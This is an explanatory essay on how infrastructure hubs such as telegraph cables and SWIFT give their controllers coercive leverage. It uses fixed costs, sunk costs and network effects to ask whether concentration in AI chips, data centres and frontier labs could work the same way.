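# How infrastructure hubs gain lasting leverage, and whether AI compute works the same way

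## What an infrastructure hub is and where its leverage comes from

An infrastructure hub is a supplier, place or system that a large share of a network's users must go through. Some hubs are physical sites, such as the points where undersea cables come ashore. Others are organisations, such as SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send one another payment instructions. Most hubs developed for commercial reasons, because one central point costs less to run, or serves users better, than many scattered ones. This concentration gives leverage to whoever controls the hub, because they can threaten to shut users out. Governments have used such threats to win concessions from banks, companies and other governments. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now depend on a few companies for chips and data centres, which raises the question of whether control over those supplies gives the same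 kind of power, and whether that power would last.

### Dependence and the outside option

Leverage is the ability of a hub's controller to make others accept demands that hurt them, because losing access to the hub would hurt them more. Suppose a buyer gains 100 a year by using a hub. Without access, it would use a worse supplier or do without, and gain 70. The 70 is the buyer's outside option, meaning the best it can do after a cut-off, and the gap of 30 measures how much it depends on the hub. If the controller makes a demand that reduces the buyer's gain by 25, the buyer complies, because the 75 it keeps is more than 70. If the demand reduces the gain by 40, the buyer keeps only 60 and does better to leave. The controller can therefore make demands that reduce the buyer's gain by up to 30.

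*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) bases its analysis of economic threats on the same comparison, which economists call the participation constraint. A target complies only if complying leaves it at least as well off as refusing. The most a buyer will give up is therefore the gap between what it earns through the hub and what it earns elsewhere, however large its total gain. A buyer that earns 1,000 through the hub and 995 elsewhere will give up at most 5. A controller who wants more than this gap has to widen it, either by making refusal worse (say, by getting other suppliers to join the boycott, so that the 70 falls to 50) or by making compliance better, with aid or a favourable deal that raises the 100 to 110.

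The figure of 30 is an upper limit, because cutting off a buyer usually hurts the hub's own side too, which gives the buyer reason to doubt the threat. Clayton and colleagues point out that a great power threatens many targets over many years, so it may carry out a threat against one of them, even at some harm to itself, to convince the rest.

### From unequal trade to central nodes

The economist Albert Hirschman explained how such gaps arise between countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a book prompted by the economic pressure Germany had put on its neighbours before the war. He argued that both sides gain from trade but do not stand to lose equally if it stops. If trade between two countries made up 2% of the larger one's total trade and 40% of the smaller one's, a stoppage would leave the smaller country with a far larger share of its trade to replace.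 It may also have shaped its farms and factories around that one customer. The larger country's threat to stop trading would therefore carry much more weight than the smaller one's.

Hirschman called this the influence effect. Trade also has a supply effect. A country can use imports to build up stocks and can shift its purchases towards partners it trusts, which makes it harder to coerce. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen, writing for interest.co.nz in March 2026, sees the supply effect again as countries stockpile rare earths and try to make more of their own semiconductors.

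Adam Smith expected free trade to spread a country's commerce over many small channels, none of which would matter much alone. Hirschman was less confident, and devised an index to measure how far a country's trade depended on a few partners. Today's version, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of each partner's share. A country that buys equally from four partners scores 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, while one that buys 70% from one partner and 10% from each of three others scores 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. Economists now apply the index mostly to companies' shares of a market, and Clayton and colleagues regret that it has lost its original focus on power between countries. A high score is at most a warning sign, because if the partner with 70% is easy to replace, the country has a good outside option and its dependence is small.

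Dependence in Hirschman's sense is between two countries, and the dependent one can look for other partners. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes a position that is harder to escape, in which traffic among thousands of parties converges on a few points. In the network theory it draws on, a node is an actor or location, a tie is a connection between two nodes, and a node's degree is the number of its ties. In many economic networks, a few nodes have a very high degree and most have a low one. One explanation is preferential attachment, in which each newcomer is slightly more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties, so slight advantages compound over time.

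Earlier scholars, notably Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, had expected several hubs to compete and imbalances to even out gradually. Farrell and Newman find the reverse in finance and on the internet. For example, about 300 cables carry 97% of intercontinental internet traffic. When a ship's anchor cut two of them near the Egyptian coast in 2008, much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia stopped working.

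A government with a hub within its reach can exploit it in two ways. It can bar others from the hub or penalise their use of it, which is called the chokepoint effect. More generally, a chokepoint is an input or link that one party can withhold and others cannot soon replace. The government can also let traffic flow through the hub and monitor it. This is called the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. Britain had this second advantage before the First World War because it was at the centre of world trade, finance and insurance. Its planners could see where strategic goods were going and how they might interrupt them.

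Farrell and Newman set two conditions for either effect. The government must have physical or legal authority over the hub, and it must have institutions, meaning laws and agencies, that can compel the hub's operator to act. They judge that the United States met both conditions for watching the internet, because it could make companies hand over data, but that it had no domestic institutions to order other states off the network. European privacy law limits what internet companies may collect and store, so European governments have less data to look at. Where the important hubs lie in several jurisdictions, the governments involved have to act together.

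### Market share, pricing power and coercion

A hub may bring a large market share, the power to raise prices and the power to coerce, which are different things, though people often confuse them. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, has the first two. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* puts its share of the market for AI graphics processors at over 80% and its gross margin at over 70%, based on figures from 2024 and 2025. The share alone would be weak evidence of power over prices, because a firm that sells 80% of a product can hardly raise its price if rivals are ready to expand and offer customers an alternative that is nearly as good. The margin is better evidence, because it shows that customers keep buying at prices where direct production costs take up less than $30 of every $100 in sales, although research and other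 overheads still have to come out of the remainder.

Clayton and colleagues treat a mark-up as only one of many concessions a target might make, along with handing over technology, giving up trade with a third country or changing a foreign policy. All of these use up the same gap. If the hub in the example raises its price by 20, the buyer's gain from using it falls to 80, and only 10 of the gap remains for political concessions. A company that charges as much as its customers will pay therefore leaves its government less to bargain with.

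The company itself is badly placed to make political demands. If it refuses to sell, it loses the sale, and it has shareholders to answer to and competition authorities to fear. It also has little use for another country's vote at the United Nations. A government does want such things, can forbid the company to sell, and does not bear most of the lost revenue. That is how the first two kinds of power can sit with a firm and the third with a state. Farrell and Newman stress that businesses built most hubs for efficiency and profit, and handed governments a lever without meaning to. (The vocabulary does not help. Economists use "market power" for the ability to charge more than cost, whereas Farrell and Newman use it for the pull of a country's large domestic market.)

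However, *Weaponized Plumbing* (Pelc, 2023), a review of Farrell and Newman's later book *Underground Empire*, describes the relationship between governments and companies as closer to an exchange of favours than to simple government control. In 2011 the National Security Agency, which runs US electronic surveillance, had 394 million dollars in its secret budget to pay companies for access to data. Intel's chief executive urged the White House to reduce America's reliance on foreign chips while the company was planning to revive a 10-billion-dollar plant in China. Intel then stood to gain more than any other firm from the chip subsidies that Congress passed in 2022. The companies were not coercing the government in these cases, but governments sometimes have to buy the cooperation of firms on their own territory.

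### How new, and how distinct?

Daniel Drezner, in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2021), accepts Farrell and Newman's concept but notes that the practice is old, since British policymakers understood the power of their financial network before the First World War. He worries more that commentators now apply the label to everything and claim more than the results support. Russia had uneven results when it used its energy transit network against its neighbours. Fears that China would exploit its place in medical supply chains during the COVID-19 pandemic proved exaggerated. China appeared to succeed when it withheld rare earths from Japan in 2010, but it ended up with less coercive power than before. In Drezner's view, control of a hub makes governments more likely to attempt coercion but does not guarantee success.

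Pelc doubts that this power can be separated from conventional kinds. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States obtained SWIFT's records only through ordinary diplomacy, by agreeing in exchange to share intelligence with European governments.

In *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion* (2021), Farrell and Newman narrow their term in response to others stretching it. A traditional sanction denies the target access to the sanctioning country's own market, while a networked sanction denies it access to the infrastructure it uses to deal with everyone else. The difference seems real, because a country that trades little with the United States has little to fear from a traditional American sanction but may lose much of its commerce to a networked one. Drezner adds that a country can leave a bad bilateral relationship more easily than a system that all its partners use.

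The narrower definition does not answer Pelc's example, however. Under Farrell and Newman's own theory we should expect such a case, because a hub in Belgium requires Washington to bargain with Europeans. In such cases diplomacy and control of the hub work together, and it is hard to say how much of the outcome each produced.

Drezner and Pelc also observe that users joined the existing networks partly because nobody had yet shown what a government could do with them. Pelc argues that America's friends and enemies alike would have resisted if they had foreseen this. Governments already watch the supply of AI chips closely, so a hub in that industry would have to form among users who know the danger.

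### Four mechanisms, and the layers of AI compute

Even so, four mechanisms can build a hub and keep it in place. A supplier must pay fixed costs before it makes its first unit, and these costs do not grow with output, so the supplier with the most customers has the lowest fixed cost per customer. A network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as more people use it, either directly or through the tools and services that a larger user base attracts. A scarce complement is something that users must combine with a product to make it useful, and that few can supply. Switching costs are what a user must spend or give up to move to another supplier. When they exceed the gain from moving, they produce lock-in, and users stay even if a rival is better. In the example, network effects mainly raise the 100, while scarce complements and switching costs hold down the 70. Fixed costs can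 do both, because they favour a large, cheap supplier and discourage alternatives.

AI compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. It comes in layers. The bottom layer is the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only one to have commercialised the extreme ultraviolet version that the latest chips require. Chip factories come next, and Taiwan's TSMC does about 90% of contract production of the most advanced chips, according to the OECD. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked to supply data quickly, and South Korea's SK Hynix makes over half of it. The finished chips are then mounted and protected in a step called packaging, which TSMC, Samsung and Intel increasingly do themselves for advanced products. Chip design is a separate business, led by Nvidia,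 and includes the software that programmers need to use the chips, such as Nvidia's CUDA. Data centres combine very large numbers of chips with power, cooling and networking. The biggest operators, known as hyperscalers, include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together have over 60% of the world cloud market. The top layer is the models, which come from frontier labs (developers of the most capable systems) such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

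These companies answer to different governments. Nvidia and the three large cloud providers are American, but ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix are not, so a government that wants to cut a buyer off from several layers will usually need other governments to cooperate.

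## Fixed costs: why one large supplier can undercut several small ones

An undersea telegraph cable costs the same to lay whether it carries ten messages a day or ten thousand. The average cost of a unit is F/q + c, where F is a fixed cost like that of laying the cable, q is the number of units sold, and c is the cost of supplying each further unit.

Suppose the fixed cost, F, is $10 billion and the cost of supplying each unit, c, is $1. A firm that sells 10 billion units spreads its fixed cost to $1 per unit, so its total cost is $2 per unit. A firm that sells 2 billion units has a fixed cost of $5 per unit and a total cost of $6. The large firm can charge $3, half of what its small rival needs to break even, and still earn a profit of $10 billion.

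Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply everything buyers want more cheaply than two or more firms could. This example fits the definition at every level of demand, because each extra firm adds $10 billion of cost without lowering any other cost. But the single firm's advantage per unit shrinks as the market grows. If demand is 10 billion units, five equal firms pay $6 a unit and a single firm pays $2. If demand is 50 billion, the five pay $2 and the single firm pays $1.20. The four extra firms add $40 billion in both cases, which is $4 a unit in the smaller market and 80 cents in the larger one. Some buyers will pay 80 cents more for a product that suits them better, or to avoid relying on one seller.

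The formula also assumes that c stays the same however much a firm sells. A firm that runs short of sites, power or skilled staff pays more for each extra unit, and beyond some size two firms may be cheaper than one. An industry can therefore be a natural monopoly at one level of demand and stop being one as demand grows.

### The threat of entry

The cheapest supplier may still have little power over its customers. In the early 1980s the economist William Baumol and his colleagues argued that even a sole supplier must keep its price low if its market is contestable, meaning that other firms can enter quickly and leave without loss. Suppose the sole supplier charges $3. A newcomer could spend $10 billion on equipment, charge $2.80, take all the customers and make $8 billion before the first firm reacted. Once the first firm cut its price, the newcomer could sell its equipment for what it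 had paid and leave. A supplier that expects this will keep its price close to $2.

The argument depends on the newcomer getting its money back when it leaves. A sunk cost is the part of a fixed cost that a firm cannot recover by leaving. An airline that gives up a route can fly its aircraft elsewhere, so little of their price is sunk in that route. But if $8 billion of the newcomer's $10 billion is sunk, the newcomer has to expect to sell at close to $1 and lose that $8 billion, because the established firm has already spent its own money and gains from any sale above $1. The newcomer therefore stays out, and the established firm can keep charging $3.

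Sunk costs matter for coercion in the same way. If entry is easy, a new supplier will set up to serve the buyers a hub has cut off, so those buyers have a good outside option even before a second supplier exists. If entry means sinking billions, there may be no investor willing to take the risk. A government might still pay for it, since it values a secure supply for reasons other than profit.

### When spending grows with the market

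Many large markets have few firms, although we might expect growth to make room for more by spreading a given fixed cost more thinly. The economist John Sutton offered an explanation in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). In some industries, technology determines how much a firm must sink, as with the price of one efficient sugar refinery. In others, firms choose how much to sink into research or advertising to make buyers prefer their product. Sutton called these chosen costs endogenous, meaning they arise from the competition itself.

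If the firms in a market have a total of $30 billion left after paying the direct costs of production, and each must sink $10 billion to take part, three firms can survive. If the market grows fivefold, they have $150 billion to share, enough for as many as fifteen firms. But in a market that size, one firm might find it worthwhile to spend $50 billion on a better product. Its rivals then have to match it or lose their customers, and once they all spend $50 billion, the market again has room for only three. Sutton compared twenty food and drink industries in six countries and found that larger markets tended to be less concentrated where firms advertised little, but not where they advertised heavily.

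This only works if many buyers will change supplier to get a better product. If most of them are content with something cheaper, firms that spend modestly can survive alongside the leaders. Sutton's theory also sets a lower limit on concentration but does not imply that one firm will win, so a market with four heavy spenders is consistent with it.

### How Britain came to own the cables

The first undersea telegraph cables were cheap. In 1851 the engineer Thomas Crampton raised £15,000, half of it his own money, and laid a cable under the English Channel that worked for 37 years (Headrick and Griset, 2001, *Submarine Telegraph Cables*). Cables across oceans cost far more. The promoters of the first Atlantic cable expected to need £350,000, as American Heritage recounts, and the British Treasury promised them £14,000 a year in return for priority for its messages. That cable failed in 1858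 after about a month.

An official inquiry soon afterwards counted 11,364 miles of cable laid, of which little more than 3,000 miles worked. According to Harris (2024), in *Submarine Telegraph Companies*, investors responded by dividing the route to India among several companies, so that a failure on one stretch would not bankrupt the others, and merged the companies once the cables were working. A dead cable in deep water had almost no resale value, so the money spent on it was a sunk cost.

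Britain had the money to take such risks. When the government nationalised the inland telegraph companies, it paid their shareholders compensation that Harris puts at about £8 million, and much of this went into ocean cables. Britain also had the manufacturer, the Telegraph Construction and Maintenance Company, which made two-thirds of all the cable laid in the nineteenth century. A cable maker and the London Gutta Percha Company had merged to form it in 1864. Gutta-percha, a relative of rubber, insulated the copper core. It came from a tree that grew only in Malaya, Borneo and Sumatra, according to Invention & Technology's *The Cable Under The Sea*, so it was a scarce complement as well as an expense. The company's first chairman, the cotton merchant John Pender, later founded a series of operating companies that became the Eastern and Associated Telegraph Companies. They eventually ran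 160,000 miles of cable, according to the website History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications.

Repairs also gave larger cable owners an advantage. Between 1873 and 1914, cables needed roughly one repair voyage a year for every 500 nautical miles. The owner of a single 2,000-mile cable would have had to keep or hire a specialised ship for about four voyages a year. An owner with 20,000 miles of cable needed about forty, enough to keep ships stationed around the world busy.

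British owners held two-thirds of the world's cable by length in 1892. By 1908 British firms held 56.2%, American firms 19.5% and French firms 9.4%, according to Daniel Headrick's *Radio Versus Cable*. Length is an imperfect measure of control. The busiest cables, across the Atlantic, belonged to American companies, but many foreign cables passed through Britain or its colonies. Eastern also controlled both the Danish company that ran the land lines across Russia to China and the American company that ran the Pacific cable. *Digital Chokepoints* (Porcellacchia, Trebesch and Wache, 2026) estimates that British-controlled cables carried 65% of the world's telegraph messages in 1900.

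The companies defended this position much as the theory of sunk costs predicts. When a French company known as PQ entered the Atlantic route, the Anglo-American Telegraph Company cut its rates by 50% and then by 84%. Anglo-American had large reserves, but PQ nearly went bankrupt, gave up its plan for a second cable and joined the cartel as a dependent member. The next challenger, the American company Commercial Cable, was stronger. It survived a price war that cut rates by half or more, and had 50% of the traffic by 1887. That year the two sides agreed to fix prices, so the threat of entry had lowered rates only during the price wars.

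Britain's dominance also lasted longest where traffic was light. On the North Atlantic, where demand was heaviest, American, German and French firms had all entered the market by the early twentieth century, and in 1911 Western Union leased the last two British-owned cables. Around Africa and Asia, Headrick and Griset note, British cables already had more than enough capacity for everyone's messages, and Eastern stayed dominant until the 1920s. We would expect roughly this from the average-cost formula, since a second cable costs much more per message on a quiet route than on a busy one. But the comparison is not a clean test, because Britain also owned many of the islands and ports where cables on the quieter routes had to land.

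### Foreign cables, war and radio

Britain began to use its position openly at the end of the century. In 1898 British and French expeditions confronted each other at Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan, and the British refused the French access to the telegraph. During the Boer War, from October 1899, Britain banned coded and foreign-language telegrams south of Aden unless they went through London for approval. This made it harder for France and Germany to communicate with their African colonies, and both protested.

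Countries other than Britain also built their own cables. They laid little before 1899, and at irregular intervals, but Porcellacchia and colleagues show that their building then rose rapidly and stayed high for about a decade, much of it on routes where Britain was already dominant. Germany opened a cable to New York in 1900 with heavy state support. American companies could have used existing British routes to Asia, but President McKinley wanted the line to the new Pacific territories "wholly under the control of the United States". Investors looking only at the traffic would have had little reason to duplicate so many cables, but governments paid to have an alternative to Britain's network.

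Germany had its own cables, but in August 1914 the Royal Navy, following prewar plans, cut those that ran through the English Channel to the United States, France, Spain, the Azores and Tenerife. German messages overseas now had to go by radio, which Britain could intercept, or over neutral countries' connections, which often ran through British-controlled stations. That is how Britain obtained the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States. Headrick calls the French and German effort to build rival networks hopeless, because cables cost too much and British ships could always cut them. That seems right about wartime, but in peacetime a country with its own cable could avoid using British ones, and Britain could prevent this only by an act of war.

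Radio did more lasting damage. At first it competed with cable on roughly equal terms. Long-wave transmitters needed enormous aerials, and a pair of transatlantic stations cost up to $4 million, while a cable cost $7 million but was more reliable. But by 1923 the Radio Corporation of America carried 30% of North Atlantic traffic and 50% of Pacific traffic. According to Headrick, this was because the cables were full and a company could build a transmitter much faster than it could lay a new cable. France, which had few cables, invested heavily in radio to get round the British network, while Britain had less reason to hurry. In 1923 France had 3,150 kilowatts of high-powered stations, compared with 700 in the whole British Empire.

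Then in 1924 Guglielmo Marconi showed that short waves could reach Australia from England. A shortwave transmitter cost one-twentieth as much as a long-wave station of the same reach and used one-fiftieth of the electricity. In the example at the start of this section, cutting F to one-twentieth, from $10 billion to $500 million, would let a firm selling only 2 billion units supply them at $1.25 each, compared with $2 for the established firm, which sells five times as many.

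The Post Office's shortwave service to Australia charged fourpence a word, a twelfth of the cable rate, and within six months shortwave had taken 65% of the cable traffic to India and Australia. Eastern announced that it would close down, sell its cables and return its reserves to shareholders. Sunk costs had protected it from rivals using the same technology, because it could match any price down to its running costs, but shortwave could make money at prices far lower than the cable companies could match.

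The British government merged the country's overseas cable and radio services so that radio would pay for the cables, which it wanted to keep for secret messages. The cables did keep British traffic private in the Second World War, while the Allies regularly read German and Japanese radio messages. Historians date the end of British dominance differently depending on what they measure. Headrick, judging by radio power, considers it over by 1923, whereas Porcellacchia and colleagues, who look mainly at cable ownership, place the handover to the United States after 1945. A government can evidently still own most of a network after its rivals have found another way to send their messages.

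### How much of the cost of AI is fixed?

For a frontier lab, the nearest equivalent to laying the cable is developing a model. Research and training use the same amount of computing power whether a thousand people or a billion people use the result. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025 and plans to spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and the other half to inference, which means running finished models for users. Most of the research share in 2024 went to experiments, so the cost of a famous model's final training run is far less than what a rival would have to spend.

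Half of OpenAI's $16 billion is fixed cost. Spread over about a billion users, that $8 billion comes to $8 per user for research and training, and inference adds another $8. A rival with the same research budget but 100 million similar users would spend $80 per user on research and training and $8 on inference. On these figures, the smaller lab's cost per user is $88 to OpenAI's $16, more than five times as high.

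This calculation is crude, and the market has not matched it. Some users are worth far more than others. A company that runs coding agents all day may bring in as much revenue as thousands of people who occasionally ask for a recipe. Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud services in 2025, yet its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A lab can make up for having fewer users if they pay more, and it does not have to match the leader's research spending.

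The inference half of the bill separates AI from ordinary software. Once a company has written a word processor, another copy costs it almost nothing, so its average cost falls towards zero as sales grow. But each answer from an AI model uses chips and electricity. If OpenAI doubled its users without changing its research budget, the fixed cost per user would fall from $8 to $4, but inference would still cost $8 per user, so the total would fall only from $16 to $12. Inference can even become more expensive as the industry grows. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in 2026 because labs wanted more chips than they could get.

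The industry's capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Most of it is not a fixed cost in the sense of the formula, because a cloud company that wants to serve twice as many customers has to buy about twice as many chips. Spending on this scale keeps out firms that cannot raise the money, but it does not give the largest cloud company a much lower cost per unit than the second or third largest.

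Chip factories are closer to the cable case. The OECD describes chip manufacturing as extremely capital-intensive, with large economies of scale, and says only very large firms can earn a satisfactory return on the most advanced plants, which take years to build. Designing a chip also costs hundreds of millions of dollars before the first sale. If fixed costs alone were to produce a hub in AI compute, it would more likely be in chip manufacturing or design than in data centres.

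The labs' recent behaviour looks like the escalation Sutton described. OpenAI's compute budget is set to triple in a year, and rivals have responded by increasing theirs. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025, for capacity at the Colossus data centres, which xAI built in Memphis to train its own models. If each competitor's spending grows with the market, even rapid growth need not bring in many new firms. But only a few years of data exist, and they show several large spenders. Epoch AI's central estimates for the top five labs at the end of 2025 are within a factor of three of one another.

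The Colossus deal also shows that much of the cost of AI compute is easier to recover than the cost of a cable was. When xAI had spare capacity, it found a competitor willing to rent it. A lab can't recover the computing time it used to train a model, and the model may be worthless if a rival's is better, but someone else can still use the chips. This makes entering the market less risky, at least while demand for chips stays high. In a slump, many companies would be trying to rent out spare chips at once.

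### How long do the chips last?

AI hardware also differs from software and cables in that it loses its value within years. Nvidia and its rivals typically release new designs every one or two years, so a lab or cloud company that wants to stay at the front has to pay much of its fixed cost repeatedly. People disagree about how often. Chips bought for $30 billion cost a company $5 billion a year if they last six years, and $15 billion a year if they last two.

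Large technology companies assume in their accounts that AI chips last five to six years. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025) argues for one to three. It cites an unnamed Google engineer who said that chips running at 60–70% of capacity survive one or two years, and three at most, because of heat and electrical wear. It also argues that chips become uneconomic before they break. By its estimate, generating text on three-year-old Nvidia H100s costs about five times as much as on the newer GB200s. The consultancy Bain had estimated that by 2030 AI firms would fall $800 billion a year short of the revenue they need. With the shorter chip life, that gap would exceed $1.5 trillion.

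The evidence on physical wear is thin because it relies heavily on one anonymous source. The argument about obsolescence is stronger, but it depends on the supply of new chips. An owner will keep an old chip running as long as an hour of its time earns more than the electricity and upkeep cost, even if a new chip would do the work for a fifth of the price. The old chip loses its value only when buyers can get enough new ones. They couldn't in 2026, and the rise in rental prices suggests that chips stay useful for longer than one to three years. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* also expected model capabilities to level off, but demand for coding and agent models grew very quickly in 2026. This doesn't prove that the five or six years in company accounts are right, since old chips could lose their value if supply catches up with demand.

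The short life of AI chips would also limit how much newcomers gain if the boom ends badly. After the telecom crash of 2001, newcomers could buy long-lived network equipment at very low prices and compete with it for years. Cheap second-hand AI chips would help an entrant for a much shorter time, although the leader's own chips lose value just as fast.

The first company to invest in telegraph cables could rely on them for decades. Headrick and Griset note that because cables lasted so long, any network consisted mainly of outdated ones, and the companies used cartels and exclusive concessions to keep newer technology out. An AI company that leads on hardware today has to replace most of it within a few years, when a well-funded rival can buy the same new chips. Its advantage then is that it has more revenue to spend on them, and that lasts only as long as its customers stay.

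## Network effects: why users gather where other users are

Customers may stay with a supplier because other customers are there. A telephone is useless to its only owner, and each household that joins the network gives the others someone new to call. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) distinguishes this direct effect from indirect ones. For example, a computer buyer benefits when many other people own the same machine because software companies write more programs for it. Similarly, foreign carmakers had trouble selling their cars at first because buyers knew that few garages could service them.

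Katz and Shapiro call the result demand-side economies of scale. Ordinary economies of scale lower a large supplier's costs, while network effects raise what buyers will pay for its product. A newcomer with enough money can build a factory as big as the leader's, but it cannot build the leader's user base. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, note that the two look alike in theory, because in both the gain per buyer rises with the number of buyers. In practice network effects are harder to deal with, because the gain depends on the choices of many separate users.

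Learning from production also differs from a network effect. A chip factory may waste less silicon after its millionth chip than after its thousandth, and that skill would still benefit new customers if all the old ones left. A telephone network, by contrast, is worth nothing to a new user if everyone else has left, however busy it used to be.

### Why nobody moves first

Suppose 100 people use network A, and each gains 0.2 for every user of the network, counting themselves. A rival network, B, has better features that are worth an extra 10 to each user. Each person gets 20 by staying on A, 10.2 by moving to B alone, and 30 if everyone moves together. So nobody gains by moving alone, even though all 100 would be better off on B.

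If some people move anyway, A becomes less attractive and B becomes more attractive. Once 25 have moved, the next person gets 15 by staying and 15.2 by moving, so that person moves too, which makes moving still more attractive to everyone left. The first 25 people are B's critical mass, and the rush that follows is called tipping. A larger network is harder to tip. If A had 1,000 users and B's features were still worth 10, B would need a critical mass of 475.

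B's owner could pay people to go first. The first person needs slightly more than 9.8, the second slightly more than 9.4, and the 25th slightly more than 0.2. These payments total about 125, and the move makes the 100 users better off by 1,000 in total, so the owner could recover the money later through fees. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis use this kind of reasoning to argue that ownership and contracts can solve many of the problems that others blame on network effects. But B's owner has to find the money first, persuade the early users that B will last, and hope that A's owner doesn't respond by paying them to stay.

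The example also shows how a network effect creates leverage. A's controller can demand up to 9.8 from any one user, even though a better network exists, because a user expelled alone gets only 10.2. It can't do this to all 100 at once, because expelling them together would solve their coordination problem and leave them better off. Expelling even 30 would be a mistake, because if those 30 all went to B, the 70 left on A would get 14 each, and any of them could get 16.2 by following.

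Where users expect others to go matters as much as where others are now. If each of the 100 believed that the rest were about to move, all of them would move. In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers first predict how large each firm's network will be, and the firms then decide how much to sell. The model can have several outcomes in which the buyers' predictions turn out to be right.

Buyers' expectations alone can determine whether a market has one firm or two. Suppose two firms sell equally good but incompatible products. With no other users, the most eager buyer would pay $10 more than either product costs to make, and this figure falls by $1 with each further million buyers. A network of 6 million people adds $8 to what every buyer will pay, and one of 12 million adds $14. If buyers expect an even split, each firm sells to 6 million people at $6 above cost. If they expect one firm to win,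 it sells to 12 million people at $12 above cost. The other firm sells nothing, because the next buyer would value a product with no network at $2 less than it costs to make.

According to Farrell and Klemperer, competition between incompatible networks is unstable at first, when a good offer or an accident can decide it, and later tips to monopoly. But Hagiu and Yoffie (2013) argue in *Network Effects* that a market tips only if network effects outweigh the differences in what customers want, and if switching networks or using several at once (multi-homing) is expensive. If people in the first example could keep A and add B for 3, they would get 20 from the users on A and 10 from B's features, less the 3 they paid for B, for a total of 27. Each person could add B without waiting for anyone else.

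Compatibility has a similar effect. If A and B were connected, a user of either could reach all 100 people, and B would win on its features alone. The network effect would still exist, but it would apply to the shared standard and give neither supplier an advantage.

The leading firm has reason to resist compatibility. If the two firms in Katz and Shapiro's model make their products compatible, a shared network of 18 million adds $17 of value for each buyer, and each firm sells to 9 million people at $9 above cost. The former monopolist's profit falls from $144 million to $81 million, although the total gain to buyers and firms rises from $216 million to $324 million. Katz and Shapiro find more generally that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society, while firms with small ones tend to favour it.

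### How unequal do networks become?

Farrell and Newman also explain hubs by preferential attachment, which the physicists Barabási and Albert turned into a simple model in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999). At each step, a new node joins the network and links to a fixed number of existing nodes. Its chance of linking to a particular node is proportional to the number of links that node already has, so a node with 40 links is four times as likely to gain the new link as a node with 10.

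A node that joins with m ties at step s has about m√(t/s) ties by step t. At step 10,000, the node from step 100 has 10m ties and the node from step 2,500 has 2m, although they differ only in age. When Barabási and Albert had newcomers choose at random instead, very well-connected nodes practically disappeared.

This explains why some nodes have many more ties than others better than it explains why one node dominates. By the same formula, the node from step 1 has 100m ties at step 10,000, about 1% of the network's roughly 10,000m ties. By step 1,000,000, its share falls to 0.1%. A larger share of traffic may pass through it, but its share of ties shrinks as the network grows. For one organisation to connect nearly every bank in the world, there must be a stronger effect, such as the benefit each bank gets from being where the others are.

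The model also predicts that the proportion of nodes with k ties falls as 1/k³, so nodes with 20 ties should be one-eighth as common as nodes with 10. Researchers call a network scale-free if this proportion falls as some fixed power of k, and for years many believed most real networks were scale-free. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 928 networks from biology, technology, transport, information and social life. They fitted the best power law to each network's most connected nodes, checked whether it was plausible, and compared it with other curves. Only 4% met their strictest standard, and 49% met none. The log-normal, another curve that allows for very large hubs, fitted at least as well as the power law in 88% of cases.

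Holme (2019) points out in *Rare and everywhere* that part of the disagreement is about definitions. In *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) allow real data to depart from a pure power law and conclude that scale-free networks are not so rare. Results can also depend on the fitting method. In *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, Wang (2026) applied two methods to Broido and Clauset's data. In 10.6% of cases, they gave different answers about whether the variance in the number of ties is finite, which bears on how extreme the largest hubs can get.

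Broido and Clauset's result weakens the idea that one process shapes most networks. Even a perfect power law would be weak evidence for preferential attachment, since other processes can produce the same curve. The result is less of a problem for Farrell and Newman, who say the exact curve doesn't matter to their argument as long as a few nodes have far more ties than the rest, which can be true of a log-normal network.

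But Broido and Clauset also found that an exponential distribution, in which very large hubs hardly ever occur, fit better than the power law in 41% of networks and worse in 33%. A large network need not have a dominant hub, so anyone who claims that an industry has one has to identify it, which is easy in international payments.

### SWIFT and the dollar

Banks created SWIFT to avoid depending on a competitor's network. Until the 1970s they sent payment instructions abroad by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. The First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed a replacement called MARTI and hoped to sell it to other banks. Its competitors in Europe and the United States worried about relying on MARTI, and in 1973 a group of them set up SWIFT as a cooperative. They based it near Brussels to keep out of the rivalry between New York and London.

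Farrell and Newman report that SWIFT's success was in doubt for much of the 1970s. When it carried its first message in 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it to send over 6.5 billion messages a year. Each new member gave the others one more bank they could reach in a common format. SWIFT refused to admit the French post office, which also ran a banking business, but in 1997 the European Commission judged that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to open its network. More institutions then joined.

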